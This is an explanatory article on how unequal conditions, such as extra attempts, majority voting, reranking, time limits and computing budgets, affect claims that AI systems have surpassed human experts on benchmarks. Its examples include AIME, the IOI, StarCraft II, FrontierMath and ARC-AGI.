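# Unequal conditions in comparisons between AI systems and human experts on benchmarks

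## What does it mean to say that an AI has passed the experts on a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to measure what a system can do and to track progress from one system to the next. The tasks may be physics exam questions, programming contest problems, questions about photographs or errands to carry out on a computer. A score of 62% is hard to interpret on its own, so developers usually report it alongside the score of people who took the test. That human score, together with the conditions under which people obtained it, is the human baseline.

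A well-known chart in the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's *AI Index Report 2026* plots the best AI score of each year on eleven benchmarks as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means the model did 5% better than the baseline. The curves for image recognition and general language understanding are at or above 100%. Those for doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics have reached 100% or come close, and the curve for using a computer is still below it.

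Showing human performance as a single line at 100% hides the differences between people. The expert range is the band of scores that human experts in the field get on a benchmark, and a crossing is the first time an AI score enters or passes that band. "Passed the experts" may therefore mean that a model has caught up with the weakest expert, the average one or the best. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) puts the experts' average at about 70% and leading models at 85–88%. These models score above the average expert, but not necessarily above every expert.

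The date when an AI is said to have passed humans can shift by decades depending on which humans it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that programs for the board game Go took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best players. For image recognition, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives three years from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

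### The conditions on each side

Every score comes from a test taken under particular conditions. For an AI, these include the set-up, which is everything around the model in a test: the prompt, the tools, the limits on output, the number of answers it generates and the method of choosing among them. For people, they include the time limit, the rules and the room where they take the test.

| Condition | What the AI may have | What the human experts may have |
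|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One answer per problem, or thousands | One sitting; some contests allow repeated submissions |
| Selection among answers | None, a vote, a scoring model that picks, or credit if any answer is right | Their own judgement; in some contests the best submission counts |
| Time | Seconds to days, often without a stated limit | A fixed period, such as five hours for three problems |
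| Computing | Anything from one processor to a large cluster | Pen and paper, or one contest computer |
| Tools | None, or a calculator, web search and the means to run code | Whatever the exam rules or the researchers allow |
| Setting | A past paper in the developer's laboratory, or the contest itself | An exam hall, a laboratory or a paid online study |
| Grading | An automatic check, the developer's staff or official judges | Official judges or the benchmark's answer key |
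| Practice | Training on vast amounts of text, perhaps including the test questions | Years of study, often with instructions and practice trials |

The single-attempt score, or pass@1, is the average share of problems solved when only one answer per problem counts. The best-of-k score, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Majority voting submits the most frequent of many answers, while reranking uses a scoring model or a set of checks to choose one. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. In a simulated entry, researchers give an AI the problems from a past contest and calculate the rank it would have had. In a live entry, the AI works on the problems during the contest, under the organisers' rules.

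Conditions are matched when the AI and the humans have, as far as possible, the same time, tools, grading and number of attempts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), similarly asks that both sides get the same instructions, answer format and access to tools.

Published human baselines often lack the detail needed to check whether people and AI systems were tested under equal conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested. To measure how much the missing details matter, they tested 153 participants on 960 image-and-question pairs. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, with the question coming before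 or after it. Accuracy ranged from 66.9% for a glimpse with the question afterwards to 81.0% for unlimited viewing with the question first. Of 20 AI models tested on the same items, 13 beat the people in the glimpse condition, but only 6 beat those who had the question first and no time limit.

These were ordinary volunteers, and exams don't limit candidates to 80 milliseconds, so the 14-point gap doesn't estimate what would happen with experts. It does show that a model can move from one side of the human baseline to the other without any change in its answers. Pay and recruitment matter too. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human scores on a set of abstract visual puzzles, warns that its averages describe internet workers paid at a particular rate and might shift with bonuses for correct answers, more time pressure or a broader sample.

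Guidelines for evaluators have begun to call for this information. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating benchmarks, gives full marks on its human performance criterion only to benchmarks that explain how that performance was measured. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to report important differences between the AI's test and the humans' test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST opened for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices for AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

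### Inflation and deflation

Take an invented test of 15 questions on which experts, in one sitting, typically get 12. A model that answers each question once gets 10. Its developer then lets it answer each question many times and counts a question as solved if any of the answers is right, and the total rises to 13. A headline that sets 13 beside 12 announces a crossing. With one attempt each, the model is still two questions short. The extra attempts inflate the crossing: they make the AI look better against the humans than matched conditions would. (Matching could also mean giving the experts many attempts, and nobody in this story knows what they would then have scored.)

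A difference in conditions deflates a crossing if it makes the AI look worse. Suppose the experts scored 12 only because they could submit their answers, learn which were wrong and try again, and would have scored 9 on one try. The model, which scored 10 on one try, then seems worse than the experts, whose published score is 12, although it would beat them under the same conditions.

An example from programming is close to this second case. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. Each run of the model produced one program, with no feedback and no second submission. The students had five hours for three tasks and up to 50 submissions per task. They saw partial results after each submission, and their best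 result on every part of a task counted. On average, the model scored above the mean contestant on one task, below the mean contestant on the other two, and below the gold medallists on all three. The retries and feedback favoured the students, so matched conditions might narrow the gaps where the model trailed, but the study did not measure by how much.

### The precedent of games

People argued about unequal conditions long before language models, mostly over games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews the main contests between people and programs since the early 1990s and the complaints that followed them.

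IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, a year after an earlier version had lost to him. Kasparov pointed out that the machine felt no fear and needed no rest, and objected that he had not been able to study its earlier games. IBM's team had prepared openings with Kasparov in mind, but none of them came up in the match. Deep Blue also ran on special hardware and used stored tables of opening and endgame positions, an aid that most competitions between humans forbid.

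Nobody worried much about how Deep Blue saw the board or moved the pieces. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, a person placed its stones, and Canaan and colleagues doubt that a camera and a robotic arm would have made the match fairer. These questions became more important with video games. In the team game Dota 2, OpenAI's program received the health and attack strength of every visible unit directly, while a human player has to click on the units one by one. OpenAI gave the program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's, but critics still saw it interrupt spells in ways that looked impossible for a human player. The early matches also left out parts of the game, most of which OpenAI restored after players protested. The program lost to professionals in 2018 and beat the world champion team in April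 2019.

The strategy game StarCraft II offers the best measurements, because its replay files record every command. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar won all ten of its matches against the professionals TLO and MaNa. DeepMind maintained that AlphaStar acted at human speed, and its average rate seemed to support this, at 180 actions a minute in one game against MaNa's 270. But Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game and consisted largely of switching back and forth between groups of units for no visible purpose, while AlphaStar's came during battle. In 15 tournament replays between humans, Korzekwa found combat peaks mostly of 200 to 350 actions a minute and no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar peaked at almost 500 or more in every win against MaNa, with no wasted clicks. Korzekwa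 concluded that speed had substantially influenced the match.

AlphaStar could also view the whole map at once, apart from areas hidden from both players. In January 2019, a version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, lost to MaNa. That single game is weak evidence that the camera caused the loss, because this version had trained for only half as long as the versions that had beaten MaNa, and he had found a blunder that it kept repeating.

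DeepMind then tightened the conditions. Its *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a later version with a camera view and a cap of 22 actions per five seconds, limits that a professional player had approved. The research paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explains that StarCraft was designed with human hands in mind, and that removing those limits "changes the nature of the game". The new version ranked above 99.8% of active players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* placed it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in Europe, or roughly the best 135. That is a remarkable result, but a weaker claim than ten straight wins over professionals. The opponents and the training had also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the limits alone.

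Canaan and colleagues sort the complaints into seven dimensions of fairness: what each side perceives, how it can act, how much it has practised, what compiled knowledge it can use, how much it can compute, whether emotion and fatigue affect it, and how much general knowledge of the world it has. The dimensions of computing and compiled knowledge apply to language models almost unchanged. Test-time compute corresponds to Deep Blue's special hardware, and web search or test questions leaked into the training data correspond to its opening tables. Unequal practice and human fatigue also recur in comparisons with language models.

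Perception and action matter little when both sides read and write text, but they matter more when a test includes pictures. On V\*, a benchmark of small details in large images, the participants of Kang and colleagues scored at best 60.6% on a two-way choice where guessing gives 50%, probably because they could not zoom in. The published human score, from the full test in its original format, is 98.95%. General knowledge of the world is the condition that has changed most since 2019, when it gave people a large advantage. Language models can follow written instructions, which AlphaStar could not do.

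Canaan and colleagues did not list the number of attempts, perhaps because a game against a live opponent allows little opportunity for repeated tries. DeepMind could pick its strongest agents from an internal tournament before a match, but AlphaStar could not play a battle a thousand times and keep the best outcome. A language model taking a written test can answer each question many times and keep the best answer.

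### Two questions in one comparison

Canaan and colleagues concluded that a completely fair contest would need an artificial player essentially equivalent to a human, but they did not think this made unequal contests worthless. Rapid action and access to large amounts of information may be unfair in a game but very welcome in a real task. Who is more able under the same rules is therefore a separate question from what a system can get done with the resources it normally has.

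Korzekwa wanted to know whether an AI makes better decisions than people, since everyone already knew that computers are faster. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) sets a stricter standard. It argues that to compare the intelligence of two systems, we should compare how efficiently each acquires a skill, given similar prior knowledge, rather than the highest skill each has reached. Even with equal rules, a score is only indirect evidence of ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a well-prepared student who panics and fails. A model can also do badly for reasons that have little to do with what it knows, such as when human participants get practice trials and the model doesn't, an imbalance noted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

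The second question calls for a test of the whole system. Burnell and colleagues favour this because developers often do not disclose how their systems work, and because a model without its tools would not represent what people use. They admit that the result is awkward, like deciding that a person has become more intelligent when handed a calculator, and they would give the human participants the same tools.

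In the invented test, comparing 10 with 12 answers the first question. The 13 would answer the second only if the model's users could recognise the right answer among many, and they have no answer key for a new problem.

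## How much do extra attempts and majority voting raise a score?

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so their answers vary between runs, and a model may fail a question once and get it right the next time. Anyone who asks a question several times must therefore decide how to turn the answers into a score. On some benchmarks, this choice has affected the score more than replacing the model with its successor.

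### Credit for any right answer

Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a p = 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in 50 tries and 99.995% in 10,000. The model is equally good at the problem in both cases and has only had more tries in the second.

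Testers do not know p and have to estimate it from n sampled answers, of which c are right. Putting c/n into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p adds less to the result than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test made of easy questions, use the standard remedy, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. It considers every possible way of picking k answers out of the n and takes the share of picks that contain at least one right answer:

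pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten answers, one of them right, and k = 5, exactly half of the possible picks include the right answer, so the estimate is 50%. The shortcut with c/n gives 41%.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists how many of 1,162 programs by an early version of the o3 model solved each problem in a set of past contests. On one problem, 57 programs were right, about 5%, which gives an estimated 40% chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds. On another, 369 were right, about 32%, and the estimate for ten tries is 98%. On several of the hardest problems, none of the programs worked, so the estimate is zero for any number of tries up to 1,162.

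A benchmark score averages such results over many problems, so it does not show how they vary from problem to problem. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% however many tries it gets. A model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any try also scores 50% on one try, but 99.9% on the best of ten. Real models fall between these two cases. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 68.7% on one try and 83.6% when one correct answer in four tries was enough. If it had had a 68.7% chance on every question, four tries would have raised its score to 99%.

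The formula applies only if someone or something can identify the correct attempt. In a programming contest, the official grader does this, and contestants may submit again after a failure. A program that checks mathematical proofs line by line can do the same outside a contest. Candidates in a written exam have nobody to ask and must hand in one answer, so they earn nothing for a correct result among the crossed-out ones. Comparing a model's best-of-k score with their marks exaggerates how far the model has surpassed them, and single-try accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate by how much.

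### Voting

Majority voting needs no grader because the system submits its most frequent answer. A cautious test-taker might do the same after working through a problem several times.

If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a sample of 64 answers will contain about 26 correct ones and about 6 of each wrong one. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, is then right more than 99% of the time, even though most of the individual answers are wrong.

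Now suppose that 40% of the answers are still right, but 50% give the same wrong answer and the other 10% are spread across different wrong answers. In a sample of 64, the right answer appears about 26 times and the common wrong answer about 32 times. Majority voting then picks the right answer only about 20% of the time, half as often as a single attempt. With 1,000 answers, it would almost never pick the right one.

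Majority voting helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer, and it hurts when a wrong answer is the most common. Careless mistakes rarely coincide on an exam that asks for a whole number between 0 and 999, but they coincide more often on four-option multiple-choice questions, which have only three wrong answers.

### Picking with a score or a check

A majority vote discards right answers when they are in the minority. Reranking can recover them by scoring or checking every answer and submitting the top-ranked answer or answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode systems used a similar method, generating up to a million programs for a problem and submitting ten. Reranking cannot do better than a perfect selector would with the same pool of answers, and how close it comes depends on how good the scoring is.

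In OpenAI's counts for o3, only 6 of the 1,162 programs for one contest problem were right. Ten random picks would have included one of them about 5% of the time, yet the first program selected using the ranking was correct. On another problem, 7 programs were right, but none of them was among the ten selected using the ranking.

Reranking is especially risky when the checks are weak. Researchers on Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), an open project to reproduce the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, took seven programming problems on which R1's programs had passed every public test and submitted those programs to Codeforces, the contest site the problems came from. All seven failed the full set of tests, because the public tests covered only short and easy inputs. A reranker that relied on the public tests would have ranked these seven wrong programs at the top.

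### o1 on a mathematics exam and a science test

All three ways of scoring were used in the launch of OpenAI's o1, a long-superseded model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) ranks o1 "among the top 500 students in the US" on the AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, in its first sentence, but does not say there how many answers o1 had generated.

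On the 2024 exams, o1 averaged 11.1 of 15 questions, or 74%, with one answer per question. A majority vote among 64 answers raised the average to 12.5, or 83%. When OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per question and used a trained scoring function to choose among them, the average rose to 13.9, or 93%. OpenAI based its top-500 claim on this last score.

A student sits the exam once and gives one answer to each question, so 11.1 is the score that comes closest to matching students' number of attempts. OpenAI gave no national rank for 11.1 or 12.5, so it is unknown whether o1 would have made the top 500 on single answers. The top-500 claim holds only for a model with 1,000 tries and a trained judge. The extra 2.8 questions inflate the comparison with students but matter little in the comparison with older models, since GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 1.8 questions on average.

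OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass the experts it had recruited to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Experts average about 70% on these questions, and o1 scored 77.3% with single answers and 78.0% with majority voting, so its lead did not depend on extra attempts. The conditions the experts worked under, including their tools and reference materials, are a separate issue.

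| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The vote raised the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1, by 12 points on the mathematics exam and 5 points on GPQA, the science test. It raised o1's score by 9 points on the mathematics exam and less than one point on GPQA. As a result, o1 scored four points higher than o1-preview on GPQA with single answers, but no higher with the vote. OpenAI's chart showed both scores, with solid bars for single answers and a shaded extension for the vote.

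Majority voting probably did little for o1 on GPQA because most of its remaining mistakes were ones it made repeatedly, which a vote can't remove. The results by subject fit this explanation. Voting raised o1's score in physics from 92.8% to 94.2% but lowered it in biology from 69.2% to 68.4%. The drop in biology is small enough to be chance, but it would also occur if o1's most common answer was wrong on one or two questions.

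### Fifty submissions at the informatics olympiad

Programming contests allow everyone several attempts, which makes them a good place to examine what equal attempts would mean. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), students get six tasks, each worth 100 points, over two days. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further on programming problems, in the 2024 contest. Like the students, the system had ten hours in total and up to 50 submissions per task.

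o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. The medal cutoffs in the IOI's official results were 216.97 for bronze, 289.31 for silver and 359.71 for gold, so o1-ioi missed a medal by about four points.

Behind those 50 submissions stood a much larger number of programs. Each IOI task consists of separately scored subtasks, mostly easier versions of the full problem with tighter limits on the input. OpenAI's engineers wrote a separate version of the task sheet for every subtask and removed everything about the others. The model then produced 10,000 programs for each. (The paper elsewhere gives 10,000 per problem.)

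To narrow down these programs, the system grouped those that behaved alike. The model wrote small generators of random test inputs and validators to check that the inputs followed the task's rules. An input counted as valid if at least three quarters of the validators accepted it. The system ran every program on 256 valid inputs and grouped programs with identical outputs, since they were probably the same solution.

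The system then ranked the programs. Each got a score from a trained scoring function and lost points for errors on the generated inputs or the public tests. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI set the weights by replaying earlier olympiads. The system submitted the best program from the best cluster, starting with the hardest subtask and cycling through the others. It stopped submitting for a subtask once it was solved. On harder subtasks that included a solved one, it discarded every program whose output differed from the known solution's.

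Students use their 50 submissions differently. The IOI's 2025 rules let them submit once a minute, or more often in the last 15 minutes. If they don't fully solve a subtask, they see their score, the first of the test cases with the lowest score, and how it failed, such as by giving a wrong output or running out of time. A student whose program is too slow can make it faster and submit again, so successive submissions are often revisions of the same idea.

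o1-ioi used the same verdicts to move on from solved subtasks and to discard candidates, but its published strategy had no step for repairing a program that had failed. It could run and correct code while writing each program, before submission. The limit of 50 therefore equalised how often each side could consult the official grader. It did not equalise the number of programs each side could write.

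OpenAI reported that fifty programs picked at random from the pool would have scored 156 points on average, so clustering and ranking added 57 points. When OpenAI lifted the submission limit and counted the best of 10,000 submissions per task, with no selection, the total rose to 362.14, about 2.5 points above the gold-medal threshold.

| System | Programs submitted per task | How OpenAI chose them | Points | Result against the 2024 medal lines |
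|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random (average) | 156 | No medal |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Clustering and reranking | 213 | No medal, four points short of bronze |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 | Gold |
| o3 | 50 | Longest reasoning among 1,024 | 395.64 | Gold |

The system scored 213 points rather than 362.14 because it could not tell which of its programs were right. The model had written correct programs, including one in the winning set that took all 100 points on the task called Nile, but without the official grader the system could not pick out enough of the others. The students had no equivalent to the 10,000 submissions per task behind the gold medal. At one submission a minute, a student would need nearly seven days for a single task. This is about as clear a case as any on record of unequal conditions inflating a claim that AI has crossed a human threshold.

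OpenAI labelled the figure as the result of a relaxed limit, but such labels get lost when results are repeated. The abstract of *OpenAI's o1 Competing on IOI*, a talk by El-Kishky (2024), one of the system's developers, gives the 213 points and says the model achieved gold "with enough submissions", but omits the number of submissions, which was 10,000.

The students soon lost their lead even under the 50-submission limit. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, tried on the same six tasks after the contest, had scored 395.64 points within that limit. Nobody had split the tasks into subtasks or designed a clustering scheme for it. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per task and submitted the 50 on which o3 had reasoned longest. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o3 had also learned in training to do some of the checking itself, by writing a slow but simple program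 and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one. The conditions were still unequal, because students don't have about a thousand programs per task from which to choose their 50 submissions.

### What happens when the number of samples varies

OpenAI published only a few points on the curve and kept its models closed. Researchers elsewhere measured some of the rest using models that anyone can download.

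In March 2025, Hugging Face tested more than 40 models on the 2024 tasks. The researchers generated 50 programs per subtask, while OpenAI had generated 200 times as many, and chose which to submit in much the same way. No model reached bronze, though o1 came very close. The researchers warned that their rule of preferring longer answers may have penalised models that do not write out their reasoning.

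The fullest measurements come from an Nvidia paper, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025). It varied the number of programs that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote for each subtask of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), while submitting at most 50 per task. The model averaged 332.27 points with 50 programs per subtask and scored 446.75 in a single run with 5,000. The medal cutoffs that year were 252.00 for bronze, 338.01 for silver and 438.30 for gold, so the hundredfold increase in samples took the model from just below silver to only eight points above the gold cutoff.

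The selection method mattered even more than the number of programs. Choosing at random from the same 5,000 programs per subtask scored 300.10. A form of majority vote, which favoured clusters whose outputs were common in the whole pool, scored 314.22. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277.36, less than random choice, although OpenAI had used the same rule to pick o3's winning submissions. The highest score, 446.75, came from a tournament in which the model itself judged one program from each cluster against each of ten opponents, and the clusters with the most wins ranked first.

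Voting added nine points to o1's score on a mathematics exam, but it is almost useless here. As the earlier arithmetic shows, correct programs are so rare on problems this hard that the largest groups tend to consist of wrong ones.

Samadi and colleagues also calculated what the best of all the programs would have scored with no limit on submissions. The gap between that score and the submitted score widened as the pool grew. More samples keep adding right answers, but they also add wrong ones, which makes the right ones harder to pick out. Larger pools also use more tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). The 5,000-program run used about 7.3 billion tokens for the programs and as many again for the tournament. A student can make only as many attempts as they can type in five hours, whereas the model's attempts were limited mostly by the budget.

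### Pooling human attempts

People also get several attempts at a problem when several teams try it. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest that the research group Epoch AI held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 to obtain a human baseline for the FrontierMath benchmark. The benchmark has 300 mathematics problems, which range from advanced undergraduate level to ones that Fields Medal winners find hard. About forty strong undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not ask an AI.

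The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams scored between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to medium effort and scored on one attempt per problem, solved 5 of the 23, or 22%. Counting a problem as solved if any of the eight teams had solved it raised the human score to about 35%. Whether the model beat the humans or clearly lost to them therefore depended on how the human score was calculated. At least one team had solved each problem that the model solved.

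Epoch AI compared the 35% to a best-of-8 score and thought it too generous to the humans, because the model had only one attempt. It thought the 19% team average was somewhat too harsh, because the contest covered four advanced fields and no team had an expert in all of them, so some teams faced problems they had no real chance of solving. It estimated that a fair human score would be 20–30%, a range that includes the model's 22%. The model and the average team differed by less than one of the 23 problems.

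Pooling the eight teams makes up for gaps in expertise as well as bad luck, because the teams knew different things. Eight runs of o4-mini share the same knowledge and differ only by chance, so a pool of several different models would be a closer match for the pooled teams. Each team was also already a pool of four or five people who could catch one another's errors before submitting an answer. Mathematicians working alone would presumably have scored lower than 19%, although the contest did not test this.

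Whether to use the average team or all teams together also affects the human baseline for the whole benchmark, where the problems had a different mix of difficulty. Reweighting the contest results to that mix gave 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams together. Epoch AI doubted the adjustment because it would also have given o4-mini 37%, nearly twice the 19% it actually scored on the full benchmark. Its best guess for the human baseline remained between 30% and 50%. A model that scored 40% would therefore be above or below the experts depending on which end of that range is used.

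### When every answer has to be right

Best-of-k scores a model on its best try, so it doesn't show how reliable the model is for someone who uses it for routine work without checking each result. The measure pass^k, which is the chance that all k answers are right, does show this. If the tries are independent and each has probability p of being right, pass^k equals p^k, which shrinks as k grows. A model that is right 98% of the time has only a 72% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right.

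Kelly and colleagues at Google built their November 2026 test around this measure. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools. The researchers used these answers to estimate a model's chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

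The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. They got at least one of the 16 answers right in every family, so their best-of-k score was 100%. When all 16 had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% on a single try to 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, so the gap between the two models grew from 6.6 points to 29.4.

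Even those drops are smaller than independent errors would have produced. Sixteen independent tries at 97.8% would all succeed 70% of the time, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% when all sixteen had to be correct. Its mistakes fell mostly on the same few questions, so extra attempts helped it little. Counting a question as correct if any of four tries succeeded raised its score by only 0.1 points, to 97.9%, but added 15 points for the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Best-of-k scoring raises an inconsistent model's score far more than a consistent one's, at least on questions as easy as these.

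Comparing the 85.8% with the human score of 90.8% on the same test understates the models' performance relative to people, because the models needed 16 correct answers in a row and people needed only one. Counting the best of 16 attempts would overstate it. Four people attempted each original question once, with pen and paper, and nobody had to answer the variants or repeat an answer. On a single try, the models scored higher. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and the errors were independent, they would have a 68% chance of getting all four questions in a family right in one round and a 21% chance of doing so in all four rounds. The 21% is certainly too low, because real people would remember their earlier answers, but nobody has measured the true figure.

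The selection of questions also favored the humans. The test included a question only if at least one of a panel of slightly older models had failed it at least once in four tries and at least three of the four people had answered it correctly. The human score was 80.3% before the researchers applied the second condition and removed faulty questions.

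## What does a very large computing budget buy, and how does it compare with the cost of an expert?

Each extra answer or page of reasoning that an AI system generates takes computing time, which costs money. Human experts cost money too, so the two can be compared in dollars per solved problem. Most benchmarks report only scores, but the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have published costs alongside scores since December 2024. This makes ARC-AGI the best place to see what a large budget adds.

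### Why each gain costs a multiple of the last

A model can use more test-time compute by reasoning for longer before it answers, or by producing many separate answers and submitting one or two of them. Longer reasoning lets the model check a result or abandon a bad idea, but the steps have to be done in order. Separate answers can be produced at the same time, so a developer with enough processors can use a hundred times the compute without waiting a hundred times as long.

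With either method, scores often rise by a similar number of points each time the budget grows by the same factor. For separate answers, this comes from how success accumulates over repeated tries. Suppose a test has ten problems that a model solves once in 10 tries, ten that it solves once in 100 and ten that it solves once in 1,000, and a perfect judge picks out any right answer. Going from 10 tries per problem to 100 adds about ten solved problems for 90 extra tries per problem. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds about nine more for 900 extra tries per problem. When the difficulties are spread out like this, the score follows the logarithm of the budget.

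The curves for longer reasoning can't be derived so simply, but the published ones look much the same. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the chart OpenAI used to introduce o1. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the model's score on the AIME, a mathematics exam, from around 20% to around 80%, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the cost axis, so outsiders could see how quickly the score rose with compute but not how much the compute cost.

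The straight line cannot continue indefinitely, because a score cannot exceed 100% and often stalls earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models get more time to think. Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's page that keeps copies of the ARC leaderboard, shows this pattern in the April results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark. The model scored 33.3% for $0.35 a task at low effort, 70.4% for $0.86 at medium, 83.3% for $1.45 at high and 85.0% for $1.87 at the highest setting. GPT-5.5 Pro scored slightly lower than that, at 84.6%, and cost more than five times as much, at $10.51 a task.

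### o3 and the half-million-dollar test

ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, comes from Chollet's 2019 paper on measuring intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated rule has changed them, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require no special knowledge, so the people in the comparison are ordinary adults or keen puzzle-solvers rather than professional experts. The official scoring allows two guesses per grid because some puzzles are ambiguous.

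On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, announced results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Earlier language models had done badly, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the o3 preview at two computing budgets on 100 unpublished puzzles.

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
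|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Total cost | $2,680 | $456,000 |

ARC Prize put the larger budget at 172 times the smaller one. Dividing the tokens by the samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both budgets, so the model used the larger budget to attempt each task many more times, not to reason for longer in each attempt. This also explains why the time per task rose only about tenfold.

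The larger budget raised the score by 11.8 points, or a little over five points for each tenfold increase in computing. The system solved roughly 12 more puzzles for the extra $453,000, or about $38,000 per additional puzzle.

The dollar figures are less certain than the token counts. OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from the prices of other models. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the first published price as $6,677 for the smaller budget on the 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high. *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that this raised the estimate for the larger budget from about $3,000 per puzzle to about $30,000. At that price even the smaller run would have cost about $20,000,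 twice the limit for the public leaderboard. The current figures date from December 2025 and use the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The token count stayed the same through these revisions, at about 57 million per puzzle in the larger run.

### Which people had o3 passed?

The H-ARC study of internet workers gives the best estimate of average human performance on ARC-AGI-1. Its 1,729 participants solved 64% of the public evaluation puzzles on average, although for 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the about ten workers assigned to the puzzle solved it. On the same 400 puzzles, the o3 preview scored 82.8% with 6 samples and 91.5% with 1,024, so it was well above the average worker even at the smaller budget.

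ARC Prize's leaderboard uses a higher human baseline. Its "human panel" score of 98% comes from one person, who attempted all 100 of the original private puzzles. A second person scored 97%, and between them they solved every puzzle. The two were not randomly sampled from the population. The o3 preview scored below both of them, even at $4,560 a task.

The enormous budget changed neither comparison, because the model beat the crowd without it and still scored below the panel with it. The only threshold between the model's two scores was the 85% required for ARC Prize's Grand Prize, which only an efficient, open-source entry could win.

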